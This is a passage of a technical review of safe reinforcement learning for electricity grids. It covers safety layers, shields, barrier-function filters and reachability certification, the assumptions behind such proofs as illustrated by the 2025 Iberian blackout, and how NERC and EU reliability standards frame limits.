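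Eichelbeck and colleagues present certifiable safety as an advantage over constrained RL, but they did not test a constrained RL method. Their baseline had a fixed penalty and no cost budget. A Lagrangian method might have reduced the shortfall, or it might have failed, as some did in the grid benchmarks. The study therefore shows that the layer beat a fixed penalty on this requirement, but it does not show how the layer would compare with constrained RL.

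No number of test days can prove that a shortfall is impossible, so the argument for certification doesn't depend on that comparison. The test was also small. The study set aside 20 days of data for evaluation, so the 50 simulated days probably repeat some of them. The results compare battery charge with the calculated safe set and do not include a simulated outage.

### Predictive safety filters

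A predictive safety filter searches for one safe plan at each step, whereas the backward calculation finds every safe state. The plan must stay within limits throughout and end in a set of states that the designers already know to be safe. Among such plans, the filter chooses the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. It carries out that action and then makes a new plan. If it cannot find one, it can follow the rest of the old plan.

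A safety filter that keeps its old plan as a fallback avoids calculating the full safe set in advance, but it has to solve a larger optimisation problem at every step. Uncertainty also makes the fallback harder to guarantee, because the old plan must work for every disturbance the designers want to cover.

*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) is software that automatically builds a generalised version of this filter. The user describes the batteries, heat pumps, lines and other equipment, and can give a range for any uncertain value, such as a charging efficiency between 90% and 99%. The software then produces the constraints for the whole range. In earlier grid studies, researchers generally had to design a safety mechanism by hand.

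In one test, controllers had to keep a house between 20°C and 22°C for 48 hours, using the previous day's outdoor temperatures as the forecast. The weather was colder than forecast for a long period. A controller that planned using only the forecast failed after about 30 hours, while three that planned for the full range of uncertainty stayed within limits. These were model predictive controllers, which choose actions by optimising a plan, not RL policies behind a filter. The paper's RL tests used perfect forecasts and reported costs rather than limit violations.

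CommonPower does not yet cover everything in the 2022 study. It lacks constraints for contingencies, such as the loss of the grid connection, which its paper lists as a future addition. To run faster, it enforces power-flow limits only for the forecast conditions, not for the whole range of uncertainty.

### Robust invariant sets

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, build a safe set into the policy. The set is robustly invariant, so from any state in it, at least one action keeps the next state in the set under every covered disturbance. They calculate the set together with a simple linear controller that is already safe, then train a neural network to find cheaper actions.

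The network's outputs always lie between −1 and 1. A formula called a gauge map maps this range onto the actions that are safe in the current state. Suppose the safe actions range from 2 MW below the linear controller's choice to 6 MW above it. An output of 0.5 becomes 3 MW above, halfway to the upper limit, and an output of −0.5 becomes 1 MW below. Every output gives a safe action, and the network can still choose any safe action.

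The gauge map therefore keeps actions within limits, as a safety layer does, without solving an optimisation problem at each step. It may also make learning easier, because different outputs lead to different actions. A layer that picks the nearest safe action moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so quite different proposals can result in the same action.

The test used a nine-bus grid with three generators and three controllable inverters, which are devices that connect batteries, wind or solar power to the grid. Each generator's rotor angle was allowed to deviate by at most 0.1 radians, because generators can fall out of step if their angles drift too far apart. The policy stayed within this limit during training and testing, and had a lower operating cost than the linear controller. A policy trained with a penalty learned to stay within the limit during training but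 exceeded it in testing. Tabas and Zhang show example runs but do not report violation rates.

The method depends on a linear model and a bound on all disturbances. Designers can count the linear model's errors as extra disturbances, but a larger bound leaves fewer safe actions. If the bound is too large, a safe set may not exist.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. A filter based on it allows the state to approach the edge, but only more and more slowly:

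$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so if $h$ starts positive it never becomes negative. Suppose frequency must not fall more than 0.07 Hz below nominal, $h$ is how far frequency is above that limit, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. Frequency may then fall no faster than 0.03 Hz per second when it is 0.03 Hz above the limit, and no faster than 0.01 Hz per second when it is 0.01 Hz above. As in the microgrid layer, a quadratic program finds the smallest correction that meets the condition.

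In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) apply this idea to the first few seconds after a sudden power imbalance. They prove that their ideal filter, which needs measurements from the whole grid, keeps frequency within the limits if the inverters have enough power. Because a central calculation would be impractical at this speed, they also design a version in which each inverter uses only its own frequency and how fast that frequency is changing. For this version, they prove bounds on how far the grid's behaviour can deviate from its behaviour under the ideal filter, so frequency can still go outside the limits.

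The local version was tested on a detailed simulation of a 39-bus grid, with frequency limits set 0.07 Hz on either side of nominal. Demand jumped by a total of 525 MW at three buses. The filters kept frequency within the limits at every inverter, whereas without them it fell too low at several. When the simulation also capped the power available from the inverters, two of them reached their caps and frequency fell below the limit at one bus. The filters also had to react quickly, because violations appeared once their time constant rose above about 12 milliseconds.

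These filters corrected ordinary frequency control rather than an RL policy, although a similar filter could correct a learned controller. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) describes barrier filters for frequency and line flows as a possible research direction. One practical problem is that calculating how fast frequency is changing amplifies measurement noise.

### Verifying the neural network itself

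Designers can also try to prove that a neural network only produces safe actions, so that it needs no correction. One way is to pass a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. Suppose a neuron outputs $2x - y$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. If $x$ is between 0.9 and 1.0 and $y$ is between 1.5 and 1.9, the output must be between 0 and 0.5. Repeating this for every neuron gives a range that contains every possible action.

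The ranges tend to become too wide after several layers, because the calculation ignores how the neurons' values depend on one another. An exact calculation can instead consider every combination of neurons being on or off. Tabas and Zhang's network has 512 such neurons in its hidden layers, which gives $2^{512}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these without checking each one, but the amount of computation can still grow very quickly with network size.

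Even an exact range of actions covers only one step. To prove that the grid stays within limits, designers must combine that range with a model of how the grid responds and repeat the calculation over time. This method, called reachability analysis, calculates a set containing every state the grid could reach. If no state in that set breaks a limit, the grid is safe for the period and disturbances considered.

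Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, use reachability analysis to certify a grid with a barrier filter. Where the filter might act, they let its command take any value in its allowed range and show that the grid stays safe whatever the value. They don't analyse a neural network, but the result would also cover one whose commands pass through the filter, without any need to examine its neurons.

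The frequency certification for the 39-bus grid covered a 2% rise in demand over 0.8 seconds, with 1% uncertainty in the forecast. Over 2.5 seconds, frequency stayed at least 0.400 Hz inside its limits of 0.5 Hz above and below nominal. The calculation took about eight minutes, which is fast enough for checks in advance but too slow for checking each action during operation.

Safety could not be certified for larger disturbances. In a simulation with a 20% rise in demand, voltage collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter. With it, the grid did not collapse during the full 3.8 seconds, but some voltages still left the permitted range because the controls weren't strong enough. For a 140-bus grid, a preparatory calculation did not finish in a practical time.

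### Methods that guarantee limits and methods that encourage them

Su and colleagues divide safe RL methods into those that can guarantee a policy stays within hard limits and those that only encourage it to. They place some methods for handling uncertainty in between, because these can limit the probability of a violation.

| Method | How it treats limits | Classification in the review |
|---|---|---|
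| Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty weight during training | Encourages |
| Barrier term | Adds a penalty to the training objective that grows without bound near a limit | Encourages |
| Gaussian process | Estimates which actions are unsafe and how uncertain the estimate is | Encourages or limits probability |
| Robust RL | Trains the policy against uncertain or worst-case conditions | Encourages or limits probability |
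| Projection | Moves a policy or an action to the nearest one that meets the constraint | Guarantees |
| Lyapunov | Restricts actions so that an energy-like quantity keeps falling | Guarantees |
| Shield | Blocks unsafe actions using rules set before training | Guarantees |
| Safety layer | Corrects each action after the policy proposes it | Guarantees |

The division is useful, but some of the labels are misleading. The barrier term in the table affects only training and doesn't check individual actions. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's filters have a similar name, but they correct actions during operation, so they are more like a safety layer.

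The microgrid layer projects each action onto a safe set. The review also counts CPO as a projection method, but CPO only constrains expected cost at each policy update, so Tabas and Zhang put it among methods that guarantee safety only in expectation.

A Lyapunov method can prove that the grid will settle down after a disturbance, but the grid may still exceed its limits on the way. For example, frequency could drop far enough to trigger load shedding before returning to normal.

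Su and colleagues acknowledge that even the methods they class as guaranteeing limits can violate them because of approximations or inaccurate models. Safety layers lose their strict guarantee if they use an approximate model, as SAVER does. A method in this group can also fail if it looks only one step ahead, as with Malik's shield, which checks actions with a simulation while the controller runs.

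A designer can combine the two groups by training a policy to avoid unsafe proposals and adding a safety layer to correct any that remain. Eichelbeck and colleagues do a simple version of this by penalizing the policy more for larger corrections. The penalty encourages the policy to need fewer corrections, but the safety guarantee still comes from the layer.

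## What does a safety proof assume, and what can break it?

A safety proof assumes that its model covers everything the real grid can do and that disturbances stay within the set the designers chose. If either assumption fails, the grid can exceed a limit even if the proof is correct. When the first large group of Spanish generators disconnected on 28 April 2025, the voltage nearby was still within the official limit, so a proof that covered only that limit would probably not have prevented the blackout.

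### The form of the guarantee

The guarantees for safety layers share one form. In the notation of the safe-set condition above, if the grid starts in $S$ and the layer always finds a safe action, then

$$x_{t+1} \in \{f(x_t,u_t,w) : w \in W\}\ \text{at every step} \;\Rightarrow\; x_t \in S\ \text{at every step}$$

The proof assumes the left-hand side, which means that the real grid always moves as the model $f$ predicts for some disturbance in $W$.

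The model can be much simpler than the grid. Eichelbeck and colleagues require only that it be an abstraction, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. For example, if a battery's real efficiency is 95%, a model that allows any efficiency between 90% and 99% covers it, but a model that fixes the efficiency at 98% does not.

If the assumptions hold, the chance of a violation is zero. It follows that

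$$P(\text{violation}) \le P(\text{an assumption fails})$$

so the proof is only as reliable as its assumptions.

### Bounded forecast errors

Eichelbeck and colleagues assume that forecast errors stay within a range that widens in proportion to how far ahead the forecast extends. Suppose the highest net load that range allows is 2 kW, and the household's two batteries hold 2.72 kWh, just enough to supply that load for an hour before they reach their minimum charge. If the main grid fails and a heater raises the load to 3 kW, the batteries reach that minimum after 40 minutes.

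Designers often base such a range on past errors, which makes it a probabilistic claim. Suppose they record the largest forecast error on each of $n$ days and set the bound at the highest value. If past and future days are interchangeable, the record over all $n+m$ days is equally likely to fall on any of them. The chance that at least one of the next $m$ days exceeds the bound is therefore

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

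With one year of data, there is a 50% chance that an error will exceed the bound in the next year. Ten years of data reduce this to 9%, and reducing it to 1% would take 99 years. The proof no longer applies once an error exceeds the bound, but the error may not break a limit, because the batteries may hold more than the minimum. Adding a margin to the bound helps, but how much it helps depends on errors larger than any in the data.

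This is a joint chance constraint in another form. The designers have applied the probability to the disturbance set instead of the controller's behaviour, so a reader of the proof may overlook it.

Future days may also differ from past ones. According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, net load on Spain's distribution grids rose by about 317 MW in the final minutes before the collapse, partly because high voltage made rooftop solar panels disconnect. Forecast errors recorded on days with normal voltage would not include that effect.

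Tabas and Zhang base their bound on the capacity of the loads and generators that the controller cannot adjust, rather than on past errors. A solar farm cannot lose more power than it can produce, so this bound is much harder to exceed, but it is also much wider.

### Network data and measurements

A safety layer relies on measurements, line data and equipment settings, any of which may be wrong or missing. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, tested how much this matters for voltage. They simulated 185 events, such as the loss of a plant or a large customer, on four test grids. For each event, their method calculates the highest voltage that each plant's overvoltage relay could measure during the next second. It certifies the event if no relay could disconnect a further plant.

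Many relays measure voltage inside the plant, behind a transformer, while operators in the control room see only the voltage on the main grid. The two voltages can differ by several percent, depending on the transformer's setting and the plant's output.

| What the operator knows about the relay's voltage | Events certified, out of 185 |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 122 |
| Measured value, accurate to 0.2% of nominal voltage | 110 |
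| Value calculated from the transformer's setting and the plant's measured power | 61 |
| Value calculated without the plant's power | 0 |
| Voltage on the main grid only | 0 |

In full simulations, 130 of the 185 events caused no further disconnections within the second, including every event the method had certified. Poor data therefore prevented the method from certifying some harmless events but did not lead it to certify a dangerous one.

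That outcome depends on knowing how poor the data are. If designers assume an error of 0.2% when the true error is 2%, the method may certify an event as safe when it would trip a plant. Spain's records of the 2025 blackout had large gaps. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) says that distribution operators lacked production data for generators below 1 MW and that plant owners lacked fault records. These gaps prevented the official expert panel from explaining some disconnections even after months of investigation.

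### Wider sets and unused capacity

Designers can make an assumption safer by widening the range of conditions it covers, but the controller then has to hold more capacity in reserve. The household's two batteries can store 13.08 kWh in total. If the layer must cover an outage with a net load of 2 kW, 10.36 kWh remains available for trading. If it must cover 5 kW, the batteries have to hold 5.78 kWh, and the energy available for trading falls by 30% to 7.30 kWh. Above 7 kW, no safe set exists because the batteries cannot discharge that fast.

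Albustami and Taha measured a similar effect. They started with relay voltages accurate to 0.2% and then assumed that each relay's trip setting was known only to within 1% of nominal voltage. On three of the four grids, the number of certified events fell from 93 to one, although the grids and events were unchanged.

These figures count lost certificates, not unused capacity. An operator who insisted on a certificate would have to lower the voltage first, for example by connecting more reactors or asking plants to absorb more reactive power. The study does not estimate the cost of doing this. It suggests that checking relay settings is more useful than refining estimates of how much reactive power each disconnected plant had absorbed, since a 30% uncertainty in those estimates removed only six of the same 93 certificates.

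### Simplified physics

Eichelbeck and colleagues' model covers only active power and ignores line losses. If the wires lose 2% of the power between the batteries and the appliances, supplying 2 kW for an hour takes about 0.04 kWh more stored energy. That is about twice the 0.019 kWh that the layer allowed the battery to discharge in the earlier one-battery example, so the true charge could end up just outside the safe set. Raising the assumed load by 2% corrects for this.

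A model that leaves out reactive power and has no variable for voltage cannot show an overvoltage, however wide a range of loads it covers. This may be acceptable for a controller that only schedules household batteries, if other equipment regulates voltage, but on a transmission grid the omission can hide the main danger.

The first large group of generators to disconnect in Spain was producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr). In a model that tracks only active power, losing this group is a modest shortfall for a country exporting about 5,000 MW. In a full alternating-current model, the loss also raises the voltage at nearby plants. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Albustami and Taha estimate that the grid lost about 100 MVAr of absorption when large plants of this kind cut their output by about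 500 MW within 48 seconds.

Even a detailed model can represent a device incorrectly. Albustami and Taha assumed that a relay's timer resets as soon as voltage falls below the relay's threshold, but the relays in one of their simulations reset only below 98% of the threshold. In three of that simulation's 33 dangerous events, the first plant to trip was one that the method had predicted would cross the threshold without tripping. The certificates still held only because the method never certifies a plant that might cross the threshold.

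### Limits and contingencies missing from the list

A safety proof covers only the limits and failures that its designers list. In August 2019, Great Britain lost about twice as much generation as its reserve covered. A controller proven safe only for losses within the reserve would have had no guarantee during that event.

Listing every combination of failures quickly becomes impractical as the number of simultaneous failures grows. The 118-bus test grid in PowerZooJax has 240 lines and generators, so there are 28,680 ways to lose two of them and about 2.3 million ways to lose three. Many of these combinations are harmless or extremely unlikely, so designers have to choose which ones to include, which is another judgement about probability.

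### When no safe action exists

Eichelbeck and colleagues assume that a safe action is always available, but a large disturbance can leave a grid with none.

In Albustami and Taha's tests, 60 events pushed at least one relay over its threshold. They then searched for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent any further plant from tripping, and found one for 34 of the events. Most of the other 26 raised the voltage too quickly. In one case, the loss of a large customer pushed a relay over its threshold within five milliseconds, while the fastest device on the grid needed 20 milliseconds to respond. A safety layer could have helped only by keeping the grid out of that state before the event.

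All 34 solutions worked for the one second that the calculation covered, but in six of them, plants started tripping later. When the calculation covered two seconds instead, those six cases needed 1.3 to 2 times as much reactive power, and no plant tripped before the simulation ended.

### Calculations that take too long

A guarantee also fails if the layer cannot finish its calculation before the controller has to act. The household layer was fast enough, but a national grid has thousands of buses. On a simulated grid with 2,000 buses, Albustami and Taha's method checked 74 events in 220 seconds on one processor core. Full simulations of the same events took 4,713 to 11,148 seconds, at least 21 times as long.

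Spain's final voltage rise and collapse took less than 90 seconds. A check that takes 220 seconds can warn operators about a dangerous state in advance, but it is too slow to help them during such a collapse. At about three seconds each, checking 28,680 pairs of failures would take one core about a day. More cores would shorten this, since each pair can be checked separately.

If the layer runs out of time, it needs a default action, and the proof has to cover that action too.

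### A shield that looks one step ahead

Malik's April 2026 claim that line limits hold regardless of the policy depends on what the shield checks. In the full, two-level version of the controller, a neural network chooses a goal for the grid's layout, and the shield checks the resulting action.

The shield checks whether any line would exceed its thermal limit at the next step. In RL2Grid, which runs on the same simulator, a step is five minutes. According to one passage, the shield also rejects actions that would split the grid, but the formulas cover only line loading, not voltage, frequency, reserve or the N-1 criterion.

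The paper is also inconsistent about what happens after a rejection. In the main text, the shield searches for an alternative action, but in the appendix, it rejects any action predicted to load a line above 98% and does nothing instead. The paper describes no check on whether doing nothing is safe. If a line has just failed and its neighbour is overloaded, doing nothing leaves the overload in place.

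Malik's own results contradict the claim. The table shows averages on the 14-bus grid, where episodes last up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Conditions | Steps survived | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no shield | Normal | 164 | 92% |
| Random actions with shield | Normal | 102 | 96% |
| Ordinary policy, no shield | Line outage | 50 | 121% |
| Ordinary policy with shield | Line outage | 158 | 114% |
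| Two-level policy with shield | Line outage | 200 | 85% |

Even with the shield, safety depended heavily on the policy. After a line outage, peak line loading averaged 114% of the limit with the ordinary policy and 85% with the two-level policy. A shield that enforced the limit regardless of the policy would have kept both averages at or below 100%. The outage itself may have caused some of the overloads before the shield could respond, but a grid operator would still have had an overloaded line.

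With the shield, episodes of random actions lasted only 102 steps in normal conditions, fewer than an ordinary policy lasted without the shield. Their average peak loading was below 100%, so something other than overloads probably ended many of them. Switching off lines can disconnect customers or split the grid even when the remaining lines have spare capacity.

On a larger grid, the shield made little difference. An unshielded policy survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. The shield predicted using a model of the simulated grid itself, so none of the tests show how well it would work with wrong network data.

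The method does support the narrower claim that, if the simulation is right, an action that passes the check will not overload a line at the next step. Malik acknowledges this short horizon and suggests looking several steps ahead in future work. In testing, the shield increased the ordinary policy's survival during outages from 50 steps to 158, but this does not prove that the grid will stay safe at every step.

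### Would a proof have prevented the Iberian blackout?

The Spanish grid's collapse on 28 April 2025 shows that a blackout can develop while a grid is within its listed limits. It is not evidence of how well RL works, because people and conventional equipment were running the grid.

Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage swung in two episodes. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes how operators responded by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors. The swings stopped, but each of these measures raised the voltage. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the same power flows through two identical lines instead of one, each carries half the current and absorbs a quarter as much reactive power, so together they absorb half as much as the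 single line did and produce twice as much.

ENTSO-E found that voltages were still within the operating range after these measures. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the grid was N-1 secure in every coordination calculation that morning. The first large group of generators then tripped while the nearby 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, below Spain's upper limit and Portugal's stricter one. A safety layer that enforced either limit on the main grid would have had no violation to correct there.

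The transformer between the grid and a plant may explain how a relay could trip when the grid was at 104.5% of its nominal voltage. If the transformer was set to raise the voltage on the plant's side by about 5%, the relay would measure about 110%, a typical trip level. The panel also found relays set to trip below the levels that the rules required, and some that tripped without the time delay needed to let a brief spike pass. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said the disconnections that triggered the blackout were incorrect under the rules. A model based on those rules would have kept the plants connected, so a safety proof that relied on it would have been wrong.

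Later in the cascade, voltage on the main grid did exceed 110% of nominal, but only for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds, according to the section of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Overvoltage caused the blackout in Spain, but under that definition there was no overvoltage violation.

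A more demanding proof might have helped. It would have to show, using the voltages and settings of the actual relays, that no plausible change in output or loss of a plant could start a cascade. The attempt would probably have failed that day, which would have been a warning. Albustami and Taha tried such a proof on their 2,000-bus grid, which imitates the Spanish mechanism. Before the voltage rise, their method flagged 46 of 74 possible events as dangerous, including the drop in renewable output that started the simulated collapse. It certified 25 events, none of which tripped another plant.

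This is good evidence that such a check is possible, but weaker evidence that it would have worked in Spain. The researchers knew from the panel's report which mechanism to look for, and they gave the method relay data that Spain's operator did not have. An operator would also have needed a way to act on the warning. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff could have connected more if a warning had come several minutes earlier, but the panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds.

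### Monitoring, fallbacks and margins

A monitor can check the assumptions while the controller runs by comparing the measurements at each step with the range the model predicted. If the model predicts that a battery will hold between 2.37 and 2.39 kWh and the meter shows 2.33, either the model or the meter is wrong, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Monitoring works best when an assumption fails slowly. On the morning of the blackout in Spain, several conventional power stations delivered the required reactive power in less than 75% of samples, and the operator could not see the shortfall in real time. A monitor could have revealed it hours before the blackout, but could have done little about a cascade in which hundreds of megawatts disconnected within two seconds.

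After an alarm, a simpler fallback controller can take over. The household's fallback could stop selling power and charge the batteries while the main grid is still available. A fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Spain's automatic load shedding was a fallback, and the panel found that it worked as designed, but it was designed for falling frequency, not for an overvoltage. More spinning mass, which slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe either, according to the panel's findings quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

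Designers can also enforce limits tighter than the real ones, so that small errors do no harm. The panel recommends an operating range of 380 to 420 kV across Europe, which would leave a 15 kV margin below the 435 kV at which Spanish plants may disconnect. That margin would not have protected the plants that tripped at 417.9 kV, so relay settings need correcting too. The panel's simulations indicate that more spare reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

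Changing how plants respond to voltage may do more to prevent cascades than refining the proof. Albustami and Taha reran the worst predicted cascade on each of three test grids, but had the renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the local voltage instead of keeping it in a fixed ratio to their output. The number of plants that tripped fell from 11 to two on the first grid, from four to none on the second and from 17 to one on the third.

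## What do supply-reliability rules require?

Grid reliability rules take several mathematical forms, so no single kind of safety guarantee fits all of them, and none of the rules requires a formal proof. Rules on line flows and recovery from failures apply to each event separately, so a good average does not make up for one long violation. Rules on frequency and customer voltage limit a total over a week or a year. Only the rules on generating capacity limit an expected value, as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does, and they apply to planning, not to an operator's actions.

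In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) standards mandatory by approving them. EU transmission operators follow Regulation 2017/1485.

### How long a flow may exceed its limit

The strictest North American rule on flows concerns interconnection reliability operating limits (IROLs). Exceeding an IROL could make the grid unstable, split it or start a cascade of failures. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) prohibits operators from exceeding an IROL continuously for longer than a set time, $T_v$. FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Clarification* (2008) gives the definition of $T_v$, which can be at most 30 minutes.

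A controller can treat this as an every-step constraint on a timer. If each step lasts $\Delta$ minutes, the timer follows

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} z_t + \Delta & \text{if the flow exceeds the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_t \le T_v \text{ at every step}$$

This rule distinguishes between the two controllers from the earlier example, which a CMDP treats as equally safe. If the limit were an IROL, 50 exceedances in a row would break the rule, but one exceedance every other day would never break it.

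However, a flow can stay within a 30-minute $T_v$ and still be over its limit 83% of the time, if it repeatedly exceeds the limit for 25 minutes and then drops below it for five. FERC was concerned about such "drifting in and out" and asked NERC to survey how common it was. The grid is two failures away from a possible cascade if operators exceed an IROL only after a failure, but it may be only one failure away if they also exceed it in normal operation.

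The ISO/RTO Council, which represents large North American grid operators, opposed an absolute ban on exceedances. It argued that operators cannot always prevent short ones, and that the extra caution under a ban would reduce usable capacity and raise costs. In 2008 FERC accepted exceedances in normal operation for the time being, as long as operators corrected them within 30 minutes. TOP-001-6 still limits only the continuous duration of an exceedance.

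For other operating limits, TOP-001-6 requires operators to start a prepared corrective plan when they find that a flow or voltage exceeds its limit, or would exceed it after a failure. The time available depends on the equipment's emergency ratings.

### Staying within limits after a listed failure

The EU regulation puts the N-1 criterion into law. The disturbance set $W$ is the operator's contingency list. After a listed failure, a line may carry a temporary overload only if the operator has already prepared a way to end the overload in time.

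Each operator writes its own contingency list, using three legal categories. An ordinary contingency is the loss of one line, generator or similar component. An exceptional contingency is the simultaneous loss of several components from a common cause, such as a storm that brings down a tower carrying two lines. Simultaneous losses with no common cause are "out of range", and operators do not have to list them.

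Operators add exceptional contingencies to the list if weather or operating conditions make them much more likely, or if they would have a high impact. They identify these contingencies with a common method, the *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) from ACER, the agency of EU energy regulators. The set $W$ can therefore change with the weather, so a safety layer built on a fixed list of single failures would not always cover what the law requires.

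The text on EUR-Lex exempts operators from the N-1 criterion during switching sequences and while they prepare and carry out corrective actions. Unless a member state decides otherwise, it also exempts them when the consequences would stay local. The article sets no maximum length for a switching sequence, so a learned controller that switches lines every few minutes could be exempt much of the time. The exception was probably written with occasional manual switching in mind.

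The wording on voltage is weaker. Operators must "endeavour" to keep steady-state voltage within a range, which is 360 to 420 kV for 400 kV grids in continental Europe. A special provision allows up to 435 kV in Spain. A proof that a controller always keeps voltage within such a range would go beyond the legal duty, although the plants that tripped in 2025 show that staying within the range is not enough to prevent a blackout.

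Long before real-time operation, planners have to check whether the grid can survive failures. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1) requires them to assess the grid every year using computer simulations. If the simulated grid fails to meet the requirements after a listed event, planners must write a plan to correct the failure. The standard became enforceable on 1 July 2023, according to Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1* (2024), a presentation by the body that enforces NERC standards in Texas.

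Requirements become less strict as failures become more severe. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (2017) includes the previous version of the standard. Under that version, planners generally could not rely on shedding load (cutting off customers) after the loss of one line or generator, beyond the customers the failure itself disconnected, though FERC accepted a narrow exception. After the loss of two lines in succession, NERC let planners shed load. A safety proof for a controller could follow the same pattern, treating load shedding as a violation after single failures and as an acceptable action after double ones.

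The list also grows after incidents. In 2009, NERC pointed out that single points of failure in protection equipment had caused three significant disturbances in five years, according to Le and Kidney's *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*. TPL-001-5.1 now includes more failures of this kind. Its steady-state rules also require planners to simulate generators tripping when voltage is too low. They do not specifically mention overvoltage, which caused the Iberian blackout, but a general duty to simulate automatic disconnections should cover it.

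### Recovering from a sudden loss

No controller can prevent the imbalance when a power station fails, so NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* (BAL-002-3) sets a deadline for correcting it. The standard measures the imbalance by the area control error (ACE), which is the difference between an area's actual and scheduled power exchange with its neighbours, adjusted for the help it owes in correcting frequency. After a large loss of supply, an area must bring ACE back to zero, or to its value before the loss if that was negative.

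The area has 15 minutes to do this, then up to 90 minutes to restore its reserve. These periods appear in NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* (2015), a draft of the previous version. The area must also prepare to have reserve at least equal to its most severe single contingency, the largest loss that one failure could cause.

Suppose an area's most severe single contingency is the loss of a 1,000 MW power station, and the station fails while the area is in balance. If nothing else happens, the area must return its area control error (ACE) to zero within 15 minutes. If a separate 300 MW plant fails eight minutes later, the combined loss is 1,300 MW, which exceeds the most severe single contingency. The area must still use its reserve, but the 15-minute deadline no longer applies. NERC's rules do not cover Great Britain, but a similar exemption would have applied there in August 2019, when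 the loss was about twice the reserve.

A second exemption covers areas that have run short of power. The area must be in a declared energy emergency, with its reserve in use and below the required level. It must also give a recovery plan with a target time to its reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the wider region. NERC added the plan requirement because FERC did not want operators to extend the deadline without telling anyone.

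BAL-002 has the same structure as a safety proof, because it requires recovery after any loss in a stated set but not after losses outside it.

### Limits on averages and shares of time

Small imbalances occur all the time, and the rules for these are closer to constrained RL. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, numbered BAL-001-2, sets a score called CPS1 that each area must meet over every 12-month period. In simplified form, the requirement is

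$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{ACE}_t}{-10B}\,\Delta F_t \;\le\; \varepsilon_1^2$$

where $t$ counts minutes, $\Delta F_t$ is the frequency error, and $B$ is a negative number that describes how much the area should help when frequency changes. The bound $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.018 Hz in the eastern grid, which covers most of the eastern United States and Canada.

Each minute counts against an area if the area's imbalance pushes frequency further from the target. Suppose $-10B$ is 1,000 MW per hertz, and the area is 50 MW short while frequency is 0.02 Hz too low. That minute contributes $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$, about three times the permitted average of 0.000324. If frequency had been 0.02 Hz too high, the same shortage would have helped the grid and contributed $-0.001$. An area can therefore offset minutes that count against it with minutes when it helps, as in a CMDP.

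The same standard also limits how long a large imbalance can last. It sets a second limit on ACE, the balancing authority ACE limit (BAAL), which an area must not exceed for more than 30 consecutive minutes. When frequency is low, the limit is

$$\text{BAAL}_{\text{low}} = -10B\,\frac{(3\varepsilon_1)^2}{F_A - F_S}$$

where $F_A$ is the actual frequency and $F_S$ the scheduled one. In the example, the area may be up to 108 MW short when frequency is 0.027 Hz low, but only 54 MW short when it is 0.054 Hz low. A controller trained only to meet the yearly average could break this second rule in a bad half-hour.

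The BAAL replaced CPS2, which required compliance only 90% of the time, according to NERC's *BAL-001-2 Background Document* (2013). CPS2 also took no account of frequency, so it often led operators to adjust ACE in the direction that made frequency worse. FERC approved the replacement in 2015.

Under the EU regulation, frequency in continental Europe should deviate from 50 Hz by more than 0.05 Hz for at most 15,000 minutes a year, or 2.9% of the time. This limit alone would permit a deviation lasting ten days, but under another article the grid enters an official "alert state" when frequency deviates by more than 0.05 Hz for more than 15 minutes, or by more than 0.1 Hz for more than five minutes.

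These are targets that operators must try to meet. If they miss one over a calendar year, they must analyse whether they are likely to miss it again and develop measures to meet it in future.

EN 50160, the European standard for voltage quality, requires 95% of the ten-minute average voltages in each week to be within 10% of nominal under normal operating conditions. A week has 1,008 such averages, so 50 of them, or more than eight hours in total, can be outside the range. A supply that was 12% low for an hour every evening would still comply, because only 42 averages a week would be outside the range. For low-voltage customers, every ten-minute average must also be between 15% below and 10% above nominal.

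The voltage tests in PowerZooJax do not show whether a controller would comply with EN 50160. They count violations across the whole feeder, whereas the standard applies at each customer's connection, and they use a range of 6% instead of 10%.

### Loss of load expectation

Capacity planners ask a different question: will there be enough power stations, storage and imports to meet demand? They measure the risk of a shortage by the loss of load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of hours a year in which supply falls short. If $c_t$ is 1 in an hour with a shortage and 0 otherwise, a LOLE standard requires

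$$\text{LOLE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{8{,}760} c_t\right] \le d$$

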